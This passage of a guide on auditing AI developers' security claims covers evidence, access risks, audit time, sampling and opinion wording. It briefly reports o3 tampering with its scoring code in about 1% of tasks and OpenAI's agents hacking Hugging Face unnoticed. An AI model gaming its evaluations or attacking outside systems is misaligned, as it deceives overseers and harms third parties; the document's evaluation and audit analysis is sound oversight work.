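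**Source code.** An auditor can read in the code what a system will do, including steps that nobody wrote down elsewhere, such as copying weights to the test servers. While lobbying the EU in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways, such as testing inputs and outputs, to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It was also about performance, and no test of a model's outputs would lead an auditor to the script that copies the weights. The code in the firm's repository may differ from the code running on its servers, so the auditor needs to compare them.

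**System and access logs.** Logs are the best evidence of what people and programs did, if nobody could have altered them. In the example, the engineer who administers the test servers can delete the record of an outside connection, so a clean log from those servers is weak evidence that no connection took place. The auditor should look for a second record that the engineer doesn't control, perhaps one kept by the internet provider. Brundage and colleagues reserve tamper-evident logging, which makes any later change detectable, for their highest assurance level.

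They also propose compute accounting, which tracks how a firm uses its computing power. An auditor could use it to find a training run that the firm never mentioned, and therefore a set of weights missing from the firm's inventory. But compute accounting is technically difficult, and at lower assurance levels the auditor will probably have to accept the firm's figures without verifying them.

**Incident records** contain only what the firm noticed and chose to write down. If they are empty, it may be that nothing happened or that nobody was looking. An auditor can test the records by checking whether they include an event it already knows about, such as a flaw that an outside researcher reported to the firm.

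**Board papers.** Minutes can show whether directors knew about a risk and who accepted it, but not what managers kept from the board. Routine exceptions also rarely reach the board. If an executive at the example developer suspended the two-person rule one evening to meet a deadline, the evidence is more likely to be in an approval email or a request ticket, so the auditor should ask for those records as well as the minutes.

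### Premises, live tests and interviews

Some weaknesses leave no written trace. Brundage and colleagues give the example of someone carrying model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. An auditor who visits can check whether the servers accept such a device and whether an ordinary staff badge opens the server room. The auditor can also do a walkthrough, following one process from start to finish while the people who carry it out explain each step.

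A firm that knows the date of a visit can tidy up beforehand, but Brundage and colleagues include short-notice inspections only at their highest assurance level. If the developer rents its servers, the company that owns the data centre also has to agree to the visit.

In a live security test, the auditor tries to do what the firm says is impossible. To test a claim about insiders, the auditor should start with an ordinary employee's permissions instead of breaking in from outside. At the example developer, an auditor with the engineer's account could try to send a harmless file, about as large as the weights, from a test server to a machine outside the company. If the file arrives, the auditor has found a working route and can check whether any alarm went off. If it doesn't, the auditor has ruled out only the routes they tried.

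Security testing needs written permission and agreed limits, because a careless tester could interrupt a training run or leave open a route they had found into the company's systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who test in good faith under published rules. They also say the lead auditor must see the findings if a separate firm does the security testing. Otherwise, each could assume the other had checked the test servers.

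Interviews are often the fastest way to learn how staff really work. Brundage and colleagues list interviews with executives, the people who run particular processes, and staff more generally. An engineer might mention within ten minutes that everyone uses the test servers because approvals for the main store take too long, a fact an auditor could miss in weeks of reading documents.

The interview has to be private, with no manager or company lawyer present, and the auditor should choose whom to see from a full staff list. People still forget things, protect colleagues or exaggerate old grievances, so the auditor should look for a record or a test that confirms what they say. A firm may instead offer a written representation, which is a signed statement from management that certain facts are true. Signing gives managers a reason to be careful, but they can only confirm what they know, and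 the example developer's managers may never have heard of the copying script.

### Testing the claim about weights

To test the example claim, the auditor would need roughly the following evidence.

| Evidence | Fault it could expose | What remains unknown if the firm refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of every copy of the weights, including backups and training snapshots | Full copies on the test servers | Whether the auditor has looked in all the places that matter |
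| Network plan and current settings | A route from the test servers to the internet | Whether a copy could leave once somebody had read it |
| Accounts and permissions of staff, contractors and AI agents | One engineer with sole control of the servers, or an agent using his credentials | Who could act alone |
| Source code of the copying script | Automatic copying without approval | Whether new copies will appear after the audit |
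| Searchable access and network logs | A past transfer, or a gap where someone deleted entries | Whether anyone has already used the route |
| Incident records | An earlier theft or near miss that the firm never followed up | Whether the firm already knew of the weakness |
| Board papers, approval emails and request tickets | An executive's suspension of the two-person rule | Whether the rule survives a deadline |
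| A visit to the premises | Servers that accept USB devices, or a door that any badge opens | Whether somebody could carry the weights out by hand |
| A live test with a harmless file | A route that works in practice, and alarms that do not | Whether the controls stop anyone outside the documents |
| A private interview with the engineer | Workarounds and undocumented copies | What staff do when the official procedure is too slow |

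The auditor needs much less of this access to reject the claim than to accept it. One working route is enough to show that the claim is false, even if nobody has used it. If the network plan and the list of permissions show that the engineer can send the weights out alone, the auditor can reject the claim even if the firm withholds its logs, though without them nobody will learn whether he sent the weights out.

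A single forgotten backup could make the public claim false, so the auditor has to be confident that it has found every copy of the weights before it accepts the claim. It can't rely on the firm's inventory alone. It might search the storage systems for files as large as the weights, or follow one model from training to release and note each place where software writes a copy. If the firm refuses both the inventory and the means to check it, the auditor may still be able to say that the main weight store is well protected, but not that the public claim is true.

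The auditor can partly replace some missing items. An engineer could sketch the network from memory if the firm withholds the plan, and approval tickets could reveal incidents missing from the register. Losing both the live test and the logs is much harder to make up for, because the auditor would then have no independent evidence that the controls work as intended.

The table leaves out the weights themselves. The auditor has to know where they are and who can reach them, but it doesn't need to read them, run the model or examine its internal states. To confirm that a file on a test server is the flagship model, the auditor can watch the firm's staff calculate a digital fingerprint of each file. Matching fingerprints show that the files are identical, though a copy in another format would have a different fingerprint and need another check.

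### The firm's objection

A developer can reasonably reply that admitting outside auditors adds people who could leak its secrets and accounts that attackers could steal. The most detailed account of these risks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, which Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) wrote, with Google's support, for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. The paper draws on three workshops and individual consultations, which together involved 39 experts.

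Hurel and colleagues pair the kinds of access an evaluator might have with the ways an attacker could exploit them, and rate most pairs as low, medium or high risk. They consider permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access overall, because an attacker could use it to remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. Permission to read the weights carries a high risk of theft. Even permission to query the model carries some risk, because a competitor can train an imitation on its answers.

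The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and they cover only the dangers of granting access. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that restricted access weakens an evaluation, but they don't rate that danger, so a firm that consulted only the ratings would find reasons to refuse access and none to grant it.

The incidents in the report by Hurel and colleagues are real, but few involve evaluators, and they say that their examples do not necessarily come from third-party evaluations. In 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In 2025, attackers stole login tokens from a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to take large amounts of customer data. In another case, a contractor for Anthropic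 left a folder of guidance for its workers open to anyone.

The LLaMA case comes closest to an audit. It is a good reason not to send outsiders copies of the weights, but it hardly applies to an auditor who works on the firm's machines and never receives a copy. The example auditor doesn't need the weights, so the firm can refuse the two most sensitive kinds of model access without harming the audit.

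The objection is stronger against the access a security auditor does need. Hurel and colleagues rate access to computing infrastructure as a high risk for stolen credentials and for permissions that stay active after the work ends. They also describe it as the hardest kind of access to detect and revoke. The auditor's working papers are dangerous too, because by the end of a successful audit they would show exactly how one person could steal the example developer's weights.

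Trade secrets are a separate worry. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues answer that employees may be the greater risk, because developers regularly try to recruit each other's researchers. Even if so, auditors add to that risk, so a firm is entitled to ask for precautions.

The developer is also entitled to contest particular requests, since an outsider can't always tell which ones are dangerous. Casper and colleagues explain that a small sample of a model's weights would probably be harmless, while certain calculations that combine weights with the model's internal signals could let somebody reconstruct the weights. They want a process in which a developer can object to such a request and get a ruling. The mediator who hears an auditor's complaints about refusals could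 also rule on these objections.

### What secure access costs the investigation

Developers and auditors can borrow most of their precautions from other industries. Each precaution makes the investigation slower or narrower, but the two sides can often reduce the delay or lost scope by planning for it in the contract.

**On-site reading.** The auditor reads sensitive documents in a room at the firm and takes no copies away. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. The auditor can also more easily ask an engineer what a document means. But the auditor has to travel, can work only when the room is open, and can't run its own software on the material. The firm also learns which documents interest the auditor. To reduce these problems, the firm could install the auditor's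 search tools in the room beforehand and let the auditor keep notes once someone has checked them for agreed categories of secrets.

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving auditors monitored, secured company devices. Hurel and colleagues add systems that block the export of files, accounts that expire automatically, and a review of everything the auditor does in each session. These measures would make it hard for an auditor to steal the weights, but they would also let the firm watch the investigation as it happens. If the example auditor opened the network settings of the test servers on Monday, the firm could see that and change the settings by Tuesday.

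Brundage and colleagues want tests to run in a secure environment where the firm can't observe or influence the auditor's work. One compromise is to record the auditor's sessions but send the recordings to an outside party, who opens them only if there is reason to suspect a leak. Auditors should never keep interview notes on a firm-issued machine, because the firm could read what its employees said in private.

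**Minimum access.** Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators request only what their agreed scope requires. This works well for a capability test, where the evaluator can plan its requests in advance, but poorly for an open-ended investigation, because the auditor can't justify a request for something it doesn't yet know exists. The firm could first give the auditor broad but shallow access, such as complete inventories and network plans, and let the auditor choose where to look more closely.

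**Split teams.** The audit team can divide sensitive material so that a leak by one member exposes only part of it. During mergers, companies similarly use "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. Within METR, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs, and everyone refers to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda".

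Splitting access among the auditors can hide the kind of fault an open-ended investigation should find. The weakness at the example developer comes from three facts in combination: the test servers hold full copies of the weights, one engineer administers those servers, and he also controls their network settings. If three auditors each learned one of these facts and couldn't discuss it, none of them would see the problem. At least one senior auditor has to see everything, and the firm has to accept that this person could do more harm than the others.

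**Vetted staff.** Firms can ask for background checks before they admit anyone. In a February 2026 description of its practices, METR says it runs background and reference checks when hiring and uses mock questioning to train new staff not to reveal secrets. It also says it allows access to most of its services only from approved devices and has its security tested and audited at least once a year. Nobody outside METR has published a test of how well these practices work.

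Vetting auditors takes time and shrinks an already small pool of specialists. Export controls may exclude some foreign nationals. The greater danger is that a firm uses vetting to keep out an auditor who asks awkward questions. An outside body could vet auditors against published criteria, and the firm could be allowed to object to a person only in writing and with reasons.

Software can let an evaluator study a model without being able to copy it. Casper and colleagues describe a system in which auditors develop tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried secure hardware that hides the model from the evaluator and the tests from the developer, though only with small models that were not in commercial use. Such tools are more useful for evaluating models than for learning how a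 company runs its servers.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise sensitive documents and leave out the secrets. An auditor should be wary of relying on these summaries for anything important. A summary might omit one unusual permission in a list of thousands, and the auditor would need that detail to find the engineer who has it.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer appoint one person to coordinate the evaluation, which saves its engineers from answering the same question several times. But if every request has to go through that person, the developer can delay or reword the awkward ones. The auditor should be able to contact staff directly and tell the liaison afterwards.

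Confidentiality rules can also limit what an auditor reports. In its policy, METR warns staff against confirming that they *don't* have access to something, because a listener could work out by elimination what they do have access to. That is sensible in casual conversation, but if the firm kept an auditor away from the test servers, the auditor has to be able to say so in its report, and its confidentiality agreement should explicitly allow this.

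## How much time and how many people the audit needs

Wider access makes an audit longer because auditors have more records to read and more tests to run. Charnock and colleagues point out that more information is of little use to evaluators with little time, because they are unlikely to get through it. A firm can therefore grant all the access an auditor requests and still prevent a proper audit by allowing too few days or too few people.

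### What takes the time

Suppose three auditors have 40 working days to test the example developer's claim about its model weights. They might spend the days as follows. The figures are invented, but most open-ended investigations go through similar stages.

| Stage | Days | What the auditors do |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining working access | 5 | Pass background checks, receive accounts, and confirm that the accounts open the right systems |
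| Learning the systems | 8 | Follow one model from training to release and note each place where software writes a copy |
| Designing tests | 6 | Decide what would prove the claim false, and agree limits so that no test interrupts a training run |
| Testing and following leads | 12 | Find the copying script, then the test servers, then the engineer who controls them |
| Repeating failed tests | 4 | Work out whether a control stopped the test file or the auditors set up the test badly |
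| Checking the firm's replies | 5 | Compare the firm's explanations with its logs and settings |

If the developer allowed only four days, the auditors would still be waiting for their accounts when the time ran out.

A security auditor can do little of the work in advance, because each developer arranges its servers, accounts and approvals in its own way. A model evaluator, by contrast, often arrives with tests that it has already run on other developers' models. Time for following up leads is also hard to schedule. If the auditors discover a script that copies files on day 20, they have to find out where else it writes them and who can read the copies, and nobody could have predicted how long that would take when the contract was signed.

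Auditors in a hurry are likely to skip the repeat tests, which tends to favour the firm. When a harmless file fails to leave the test server, a control may have blocked it or an auditor may have mistyped an address, and the notes look the same in both cases. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't rerun failed tests or design new ones, so they rely on existing tools and mostly find obvious faults.

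The firm should have a chance to correct factual errors before the report is final, but the auditor then has to check the corrections. If the firm replies that it blocked outside connections from the test servers in March, somebody has to look at the settings and try a connection. A firm's evidence can also be weaker than it first appears. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that a survey of model use cited by Anthropic provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. An auditor who had time only to read the survey's result would have missed these problems.

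### When the clock should start

The audit period should start when the auditor can begin work, which is usually well after the two sides sign the contract. Suppose the developer promises 20 business days from signature, issues accounts on day 6 and delivers searchable logs on day 12. The auditor then has only eight days with the logs, the evidence it needs most, but the developer can truthfully announce a 20-day audit.

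A better contract would list a few conditions for starting, such as working accounts, the inventory of weight copies and the first interviews. It should also set a deadline for the firm to meet them, or the audit might never begin.

Some events should extend the period. If the firm delivers a record three days late, or a change to its systems locks the auditor out for three days, the auditor should get those days back. A new copy of the weights, a major change to the network or a security incident during the audit should also add time, because each gives the auditor something new to examine. Delays caused by the auditor's own poor planning shouldn't extend the period.

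The firm needs some protection against an open-ended audit. One solution is to give the auditor a reserve of perhaps ten days to follow leads without asking permission. Any further extension would then require both sides to agree. Both should keep a dated list of requests and answers so that they can later settle who caused a delay.

### The periods evaluators have had

Most published figures for how long evaluators had access come from evaluations of models before release. According to Charnock and colleagues, these range from no pre-release access to more than 20 business days, with some evaluators getting less than a week. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, had about a week or less.

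The clearest benchmark is the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), under which developers should give evaluators enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. This wording allows a shorter or longer period, so a short one doesn't prove that a developer broke the Code, although Charnock and colleagues at one point describe the 20 days as a requirement. A developer may also skip outside evaluation when a new model is similar to one already accepted as safe, or when it has searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any.

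The 20-day figure applies to model evaluations. For security, the Code calls for regular independent reviews "as appropriate" where a firm lacks the expertise to validate its own protections, but sets no length for them. An auditor of the example claim could cite the 20 days in a negotiation, but should treat them as a minimum because it has to learn the developer's systems before designing a useful test.

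Another part of the Code could save the auditors some of that time. Signatories should keep a secure register of every device and location where they store the parameters of unreleased models. If the example developer kept one, the auditors could begin with a list of places to check, though they would still have to look for copies that weren't listed.

### OpenAI's o3

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of the new o3 model had days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

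METR had somewhat longer, 15 days according to OpenAI's *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, and worked on earlier versions of the two models. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR still called this "a relatively short time" and said it had tried only simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task. TechCrunch later clarified, in a correction that appears in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, that METR had not meant to suggest it had less time for o3 than for o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model. The o3 case is therefore good evidence that testing time was short, but weak evidence that METR got less time than before.

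The 15 days were enough to find one serious fault. METR caught o3 trying to cheat in about 1% of its task attempts, for instance by tampering with the code that measured its score. METR saw no sign that the model was deliberately hiding its abilities, but OpenAI acknowledges in its card that this might not show up in the model's outputs.

The EU published its benchmark three months after the o3 release, and by late 2026 some outside teams were working inside developers for weeks or months, under agreements that started with OpenAI and Anthropic. But after the benchmark was published, outside teams still got a week or less for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longer agreements mostly concern model behaviour, so a security auditor may not get similar terms.

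### How many permissions to check

An auditor that can't check everything has to choose a sample. Suppose the example developer has 400 access permissions for its weights, and 4 of them are faulty because they let one person copy the weights without a second person's approval. If the auditor checks 40 permissions at random, it has only about a 34% chance of finding any of the faulty ones.

For N permissions, of which K are faulty and the auditor checks n, the formula is:

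P(at least one fault found) = 1 − C(N − K, n) ÷ C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no faulty permission. In the example it is (360 × 359 × 358 × 357) ÷ (400 × 399 × 398 × 397), or about 0.655, because all four faults must be among the 360 unchecked permissions.

To raise the chance to 95%, the auditor has to check about 210 permissions, more than half of the total. For each one, somebody has to find out who holds the permission and why. If that takes half an hour, one person needs two and a half days for 40 checks and about 13 days for 210.

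The result changes a great deal with the number of faults and how easy they are to find:

| Situation | What the auditor checks | Chance of finding at least one fault |
|---|---|---|
| 4 faults among 400 | 40 at random | 34% |
| 4 faults among 400 | 210 at random | 95% |
| 1 fault among 400 | 40 at random | 10% |
| 1 fault among 400 | 380 at random | 95% |
| 4 faults, and the auditor recognises each one only half the time | 40 at random | 19% |
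| 4 faults, and the auditor recognises each one only half the time | All 400 | 94% |
| 4 faults, all on one of 40 servers with 10 permissions each | Every permission on 4 random servers | 10% |
| 4 faults missing from the list of 400 | All 400 | 0% |

The rows with one fault matter most for this claim, because a single faulty permission makes it false. An auditor who checks 40 permissions and finds no faults learns something about how common faults are, but has little reason to conclude that there are none.

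A check doesn't always reveal a hidden fault, which lowers the auditor's chance of finding one. For example, a permission may look harmless in the list but be dangerous because its holder also controls the network settings. If the auditor recognises each fault only half the time, its chance of finding a fault is below 95% even if it checks every permission. If the developer's list covers only the main weight store, no sample from it will include permissions for the test servers.

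Clustering of faults matters when the auditor samples whole groups of permissions. Logging in to 4 servers and checking everything on them is quicker than checking 40 permissions picked from all over the network, but if all the faults are on one server, the chance of finding at least one falls from 34% to 10%. Drawing individual permissions at random keeps the chance at 34% however the faults cluster. Once the auditor has found one fault, clustering helps, as long as there is time to check the rest of that server.

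### Can six people audit a large developer?

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

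Jacob Krell of the cybersecurity company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He said that large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and processes that have been examined for decades. He expects a team of six to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports while also designing its own tests. In his experience of large security audits, two auditors find real faults in the areas they reach, but their conclusions about everything else are "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

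The usual reply is that a good auditor chooses what to check instead of sampling at random. Suppose the example auditor checks 40 of the 50 permissions whose holders can both read the weights and change network settings. If all four faults are among those 50, the auditor has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one. If only one is, the chance of finding it is 80%, over twice the chance of finding any fault with 40 random checks. Software can do better where the firm's records are complete, because a program can search all 400 permissions for people who hold both rights.

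Risk-based selection depends on the auditor's judgment of where the risk lies. If all four faults are outside the group of 50, checking that group will find none of them. The auditor should therefore spend part of its time on a random sample from the rest. If all four faults were among the other 350 permissions, ten random checks would find at least one only about 11% of the time. A random sample also lets the auditor estimate how common faults are across the whole firm, which a sample of the most suspicious cases can't do.

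Krell is right about an opinion on the whole company, because even with better selection, six people can't examine every team, server and decision at a large developer. Their report shouldn't suggest that they did. But six people could probably settle a narrow claim such as the one about weights, especially if it is false, because one working route is enough to reject it. They also work faster if they already know the firm. Some of METR's team had that advantage because, according to Infobae, METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year.

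The mix of skills matters as much as the number of people. The example audit needs someone who can read network settings, someone who understands how developers train and store models, and someone who can interview staff. Six experts in model behaviour couldn't replace them. Doubling the team doesn't halve the calendar time, because each newcomer has to learn the systems first and extra people can't make the firm answer requests faster.

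The Code calls for "adequate staffing" in model evaluations but lets developers rely on an outside evaluator's own assurance that it has enough people. An auditor that wants the contract has a reason to give that assurance too easily. The contract should name the people, their skills and the days each will work, so that anyone with access to those terms can judge the staffing.

### What delay costs the firm

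A longer audit also burdens the developer. Charnock and colleagues note that the developer's staff have to supervise the evaluators for longer and that it may have to postpone a release. A model can also change so much during 20 business days that the evaluators test a different version from the one the public receives. A firm that waits a month while a competitor releases its model may lose customers, and it will press for a shorter audit next time.

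The developer can partly make up for a short audit by giving evaluators better information and deeper access. Charnock and colleagues suggest that fuller information helps evaluators interpret results sooner, and that access to the probabilities behind a model's answers lets them reach a reliable result with fewer runs. In a security audit, searchable logs and an accurate network plan could save days. But deeper access often takes more time to use, which limits the time saved.

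Security audits can avoid much of the conflict with release dates. Evaluators can't test a new model before it exists, but security auditors can examine the test servers, the permissions and the two-person rule at any time of year. The developer could schedule the main audit for a quiet month and leave only a short check for the period before release, to confirm that nobody has copied the new model's weights to an unexpected place. That check should come early, because someone could steal the model while the developer is still training it.

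### Periodic and event-triggered audits

Brundage and colleagues propose three kinds of review. Periodic deep audits would cover things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. Event-triggered reviews would follow a new release, a serious incident or another major change, and automated monitoring would cover fast-changing settings. They warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion remains valid.

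In the example, an auditor could accept the claim on the condition that no new location holds the full weights and no employee gains control of both a weight store and its network settings. A program could check the permissions every night and alert the auditor if an employee had gained such control. With only an annual audit, such as the one Illinois will require, such a fault could last for most of a year. But the program could check only the systems it was connected to, so the auditor would still have to look for forgotten copies in person.

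Reviews triggered by an incident can also be rushed. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work as an attempt to form an independent understanding of how the agents behaved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 7 and 13 July.

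Three people covered a lot of material in that time. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and set unusually high limits on how much the investigators could use its models, so that they could analyse the transcripts quickly. But OpenAI was still investigating the attack, and its understanding kept changing. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

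For future incidents, METR proposes a narrow first investigation to establish the basic facts quickly, followed by a more thorough one. In the second, investigators would need to run the models involved, reconstruct the incident, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If someone had copied the example developer's weights, the first team should start by saving the network logs, because the engineer who runs the test servers can delete them. Finding out how long the route had been open could wait for the second investigation.

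A firm shouldn't rely on event-triggered audits alone, because they happen only if somebody notices the event. According to Fortune, OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face. An engineer who copied the weights and deleted the record would not trigger a review, and only a periodic audit would have a chance of finding the route he used.

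## Writing the opinion and stating whether access and time were adequate

When the time runs out, the auditor has to write a conclusion that outsiders can use, usually with some evidence still missing. AI auditors have no settled rules for this, but financial auditors have detailed ones, and the European Union has written some for auditors of large online platforms.

### The four forms of opinion

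The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its *AS 3101* allows an unqualified opinion only if the auditor has followed the board's standards and concluded that the accounts are fair "in all material respects", meaning that they contain no error large enough to matter to a reader.

If the auditor can't say that, it has to choose between a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion and a disclaimer. The international standard for making this choice is in IRBA's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor’s Report*, the text that South Africa's audit regulator publishes. The choice depends on whether the auditor found an error or lacked evidence, and on how far the effects could spread:

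| What the auditor faces | Material but confined effects | Material and pervasive effects |
|---|---|---|
| An error in the accounts | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| Too little evidence to decide | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer |

An effect is pervasive if it reaches beyond particular items in the accounts, could involve a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concerns a disclosure that readers need in order to understand the rest.

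The example claim, that no single employee can copy the model weights out of the developer's systems, leaves little room for a qualified opinion because it covers every employee and every copy. Suppose the auditor could not examine the test servers. If those servers held only an early, much weaker model, the auditor could accept the claim except for them, and the reader would still learn that the flagship model was well protected. But if they held full copies of the flagship, excluding them would leave almost nothing of the claim, so the auditor should disclaim. If the auditor instead managed to send a file out through the test servers using the engineer's account alone, the auditor should give an adverse opinion.

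The PCAOB's *AS 3105* allows an auditor to disclaim an opinion when it could not do enough work to form one, but not because it believes the accounts are materially wrong. An auditor that has found a serious fault may still be tempted to disclaim, because "no opinion" embarrasses the client less than "the claim is false".

### From a refused request to a disclaimer

Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor can give an unqualified opinion only if it was able to carry out every procedure it considered necessary. If an auditor thought a live test was essential, was refused one and found no substitute, it could not accept the example claim without reservation, however good the other evidence looked.

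ISA 705 recognises three causes of a scope limitation: events outside the firm's control, such as the destruction of its records; the nature or timing of the auditor's work, such as when a firm appoints its auditor too late to observe the annual stock count; and limits imposed by management. A shortage of time could have either of the last two causes. If the example developer allows four days for work that needs forty, management has imposed a limitation, just as if it had refused the auditor access.

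A refusal doesn't count as a scope limitation if the auditor can get sufficient evidence another way. If the developer withholds its network plan but lets the auditor read the live settings of every server, the auditor loses some time but can still get the evidence it needs.

ISA 705 sets out what the auditor must do when management imposes a limit that is likely to affect the opinion:

1. Ask management to remove the limit.
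2. If management refuses, tell the people who oversee it, usually the board, and look for other ways to get the evidence.
3. If there are none, and the possible effects are material but confined, give a qualified opinion.
4. If the possible effects are pervasive, withdraw from the audit where that is practicable and lawful, and otherwise disclaim.

The PCAOB is stricter at the third step. When a client imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion. This presumption suits AI security audits well because the developer knows what is on the test servers it has chosen to withhold, while the auditor can only guess whether a problem there is "confined".

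Withdrawal is less suited to AI audits because the public might never learn that a voluntary audit had begun, whereas investors usually hear when a listed company's auditor withdraws. ISA 705 allows an auditor who has nearly finished to complete what it can, disclaim an opinion and explain the limitation in its report before withdrawing. AI audit contracts should make this the normal procedure at any stage, so that an auditor who withdraws always leaves a report.

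### Wording that readers can't miss

Both standards regulate individual phrases. A qualified opinion has to say "except for" or something very close to it, because the standard-setters consider "subject to" and "with the foregoing explanation" too weak. The auditor also has to give the reasons in its own report, and the PCAOB does not let the auditor leave the explanation to a note written by the client.

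The PCAOB also rejects the wording "except for the above-mentioned limitation on the scope of our audit", because the exception has to concern what the missing evidence might have shown. For the example developer, "except that we did not examine the test servers" describes only the auditor's work. A hospital or an insurer could learn what might go wrong if the auditor instead wrote "except that one employee may be able to copy the weights from servers we did not examine".

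Another rule suits AI security less well. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole may not give a favourable opinion on one part of them, and the PCAOB tells the auditor not to list the procedures it carried out, since either could overshadow the disclaimer. But a customer of the example developer would want to know that the auditor had tested the main weight store thoroughly and found it sound. It seems better to allow such findings if the disclaimer comes first and the contract forbids the developer to quote them without it. Unfavourable findings don't need these conditions, and under both standards an auditor who disclaims must still report any other serious problem it knows about.

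### What EU law requires of platform auditors

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, makes the largest platforms and search engines pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Under Article 37, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, the auditor gives an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the auditor could not audit something or reach an opinion, its report must explain the circumstances and reasons.

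The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) requires an audit long enough for the auditor to reach a "reasonable level of assurance", which it defines as high but not absolute. It does not specify a number of days. The platform must provide access to data, systems, test environments, staff and premises without undue delay.

Several of the rules let readers judge the audit for themselves. The platform and the auditor must sign an agreement that sets the start and end dates and the procedures for requesting data and resolving disputes, and the auditor must attach that agreement to its report. The auditor must also justify its sample sizes, describe any change to its planned methods, and assess whether the platform met its legal duty to cooperate with the audit. The dates show how long the audit lasted, but the regulation does not require the auditor to say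 how many hours its staff worked.

Read literally, the regulation has a loophole that could let an auditor skip the hardest obligations and still give an overall opinion of "positive with comments". A "positive" opinion requires every individual conclusion to be positive, so one unexamined obligation rules it out, but "positive with comments" requires only that the auditor reached no negative conclusion and attached comments to at least one favourable one. The auditor would still have to explain the omissions, but someone who read only the grade would not know about them.

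### What the first platform audits did with the duty to explain

Nineteen companies published the first round of DSA audit reports at the end of 2024. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, read most of them and found large gaps where the Commission was already investigating a platform. The accounting firm EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including those on assessing and reducing the risks the service poses to society. EY said it could not obtain enough evidence because the investigation might produce significant contrary evidence. It also said the company had cooperated fully and imposed no limits.

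EY therefore met the duty to explain, but its explanation is hard to accept. An investigator could always find something the auditor missed, and if that possibility prevented an opinion, no auditor could give one on any disputed matter. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that permits such gaps, and points out that an audit is most useful where a regulator already suspects a breach.

The practice was widespread. KPMG, which audited TikTok and left similar gaps in its own report, compared the whole round and counted two overall disclaimers, along with disclaimers on individual obligations for every platform under investigation. But an investigation need not stop an auditor from reaching a conclusion. According to Holznagel, FTI Consulting examined X's risk assessments while the Commission was investigating them, and reported that it had seen no evidence of a robust and effective process.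 KPMG says it is unclear which assurance standard the X report followed, while 17 of the other reports used the same one. This makes it harder for a reader to tell how FTI reached its conclusion.

A platform can also present a disclosed gap favourably. Meta (2024) announced that it had received no adverse conclusions and that nothing had met the threshold for full non-compliance. It described the 14 provisions without a conclusion as under investigation. This was all accurate, but a hurried reader could easily take "no adverse conclusions" to cover the provisions that EY had not judged.

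Some of the disclosure rules worked. Because auditors had to attach their contracts, Holznagel could see that EY and Meta had agreed in advance that EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. That helps explain why EY's test of compliance was mostly copied from the legal text, with Meta's own definitions added. X's audit report, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), has a field on its first page of facts for whether the audit covers all applicable obligations. AI audit reports could easily include the same field.

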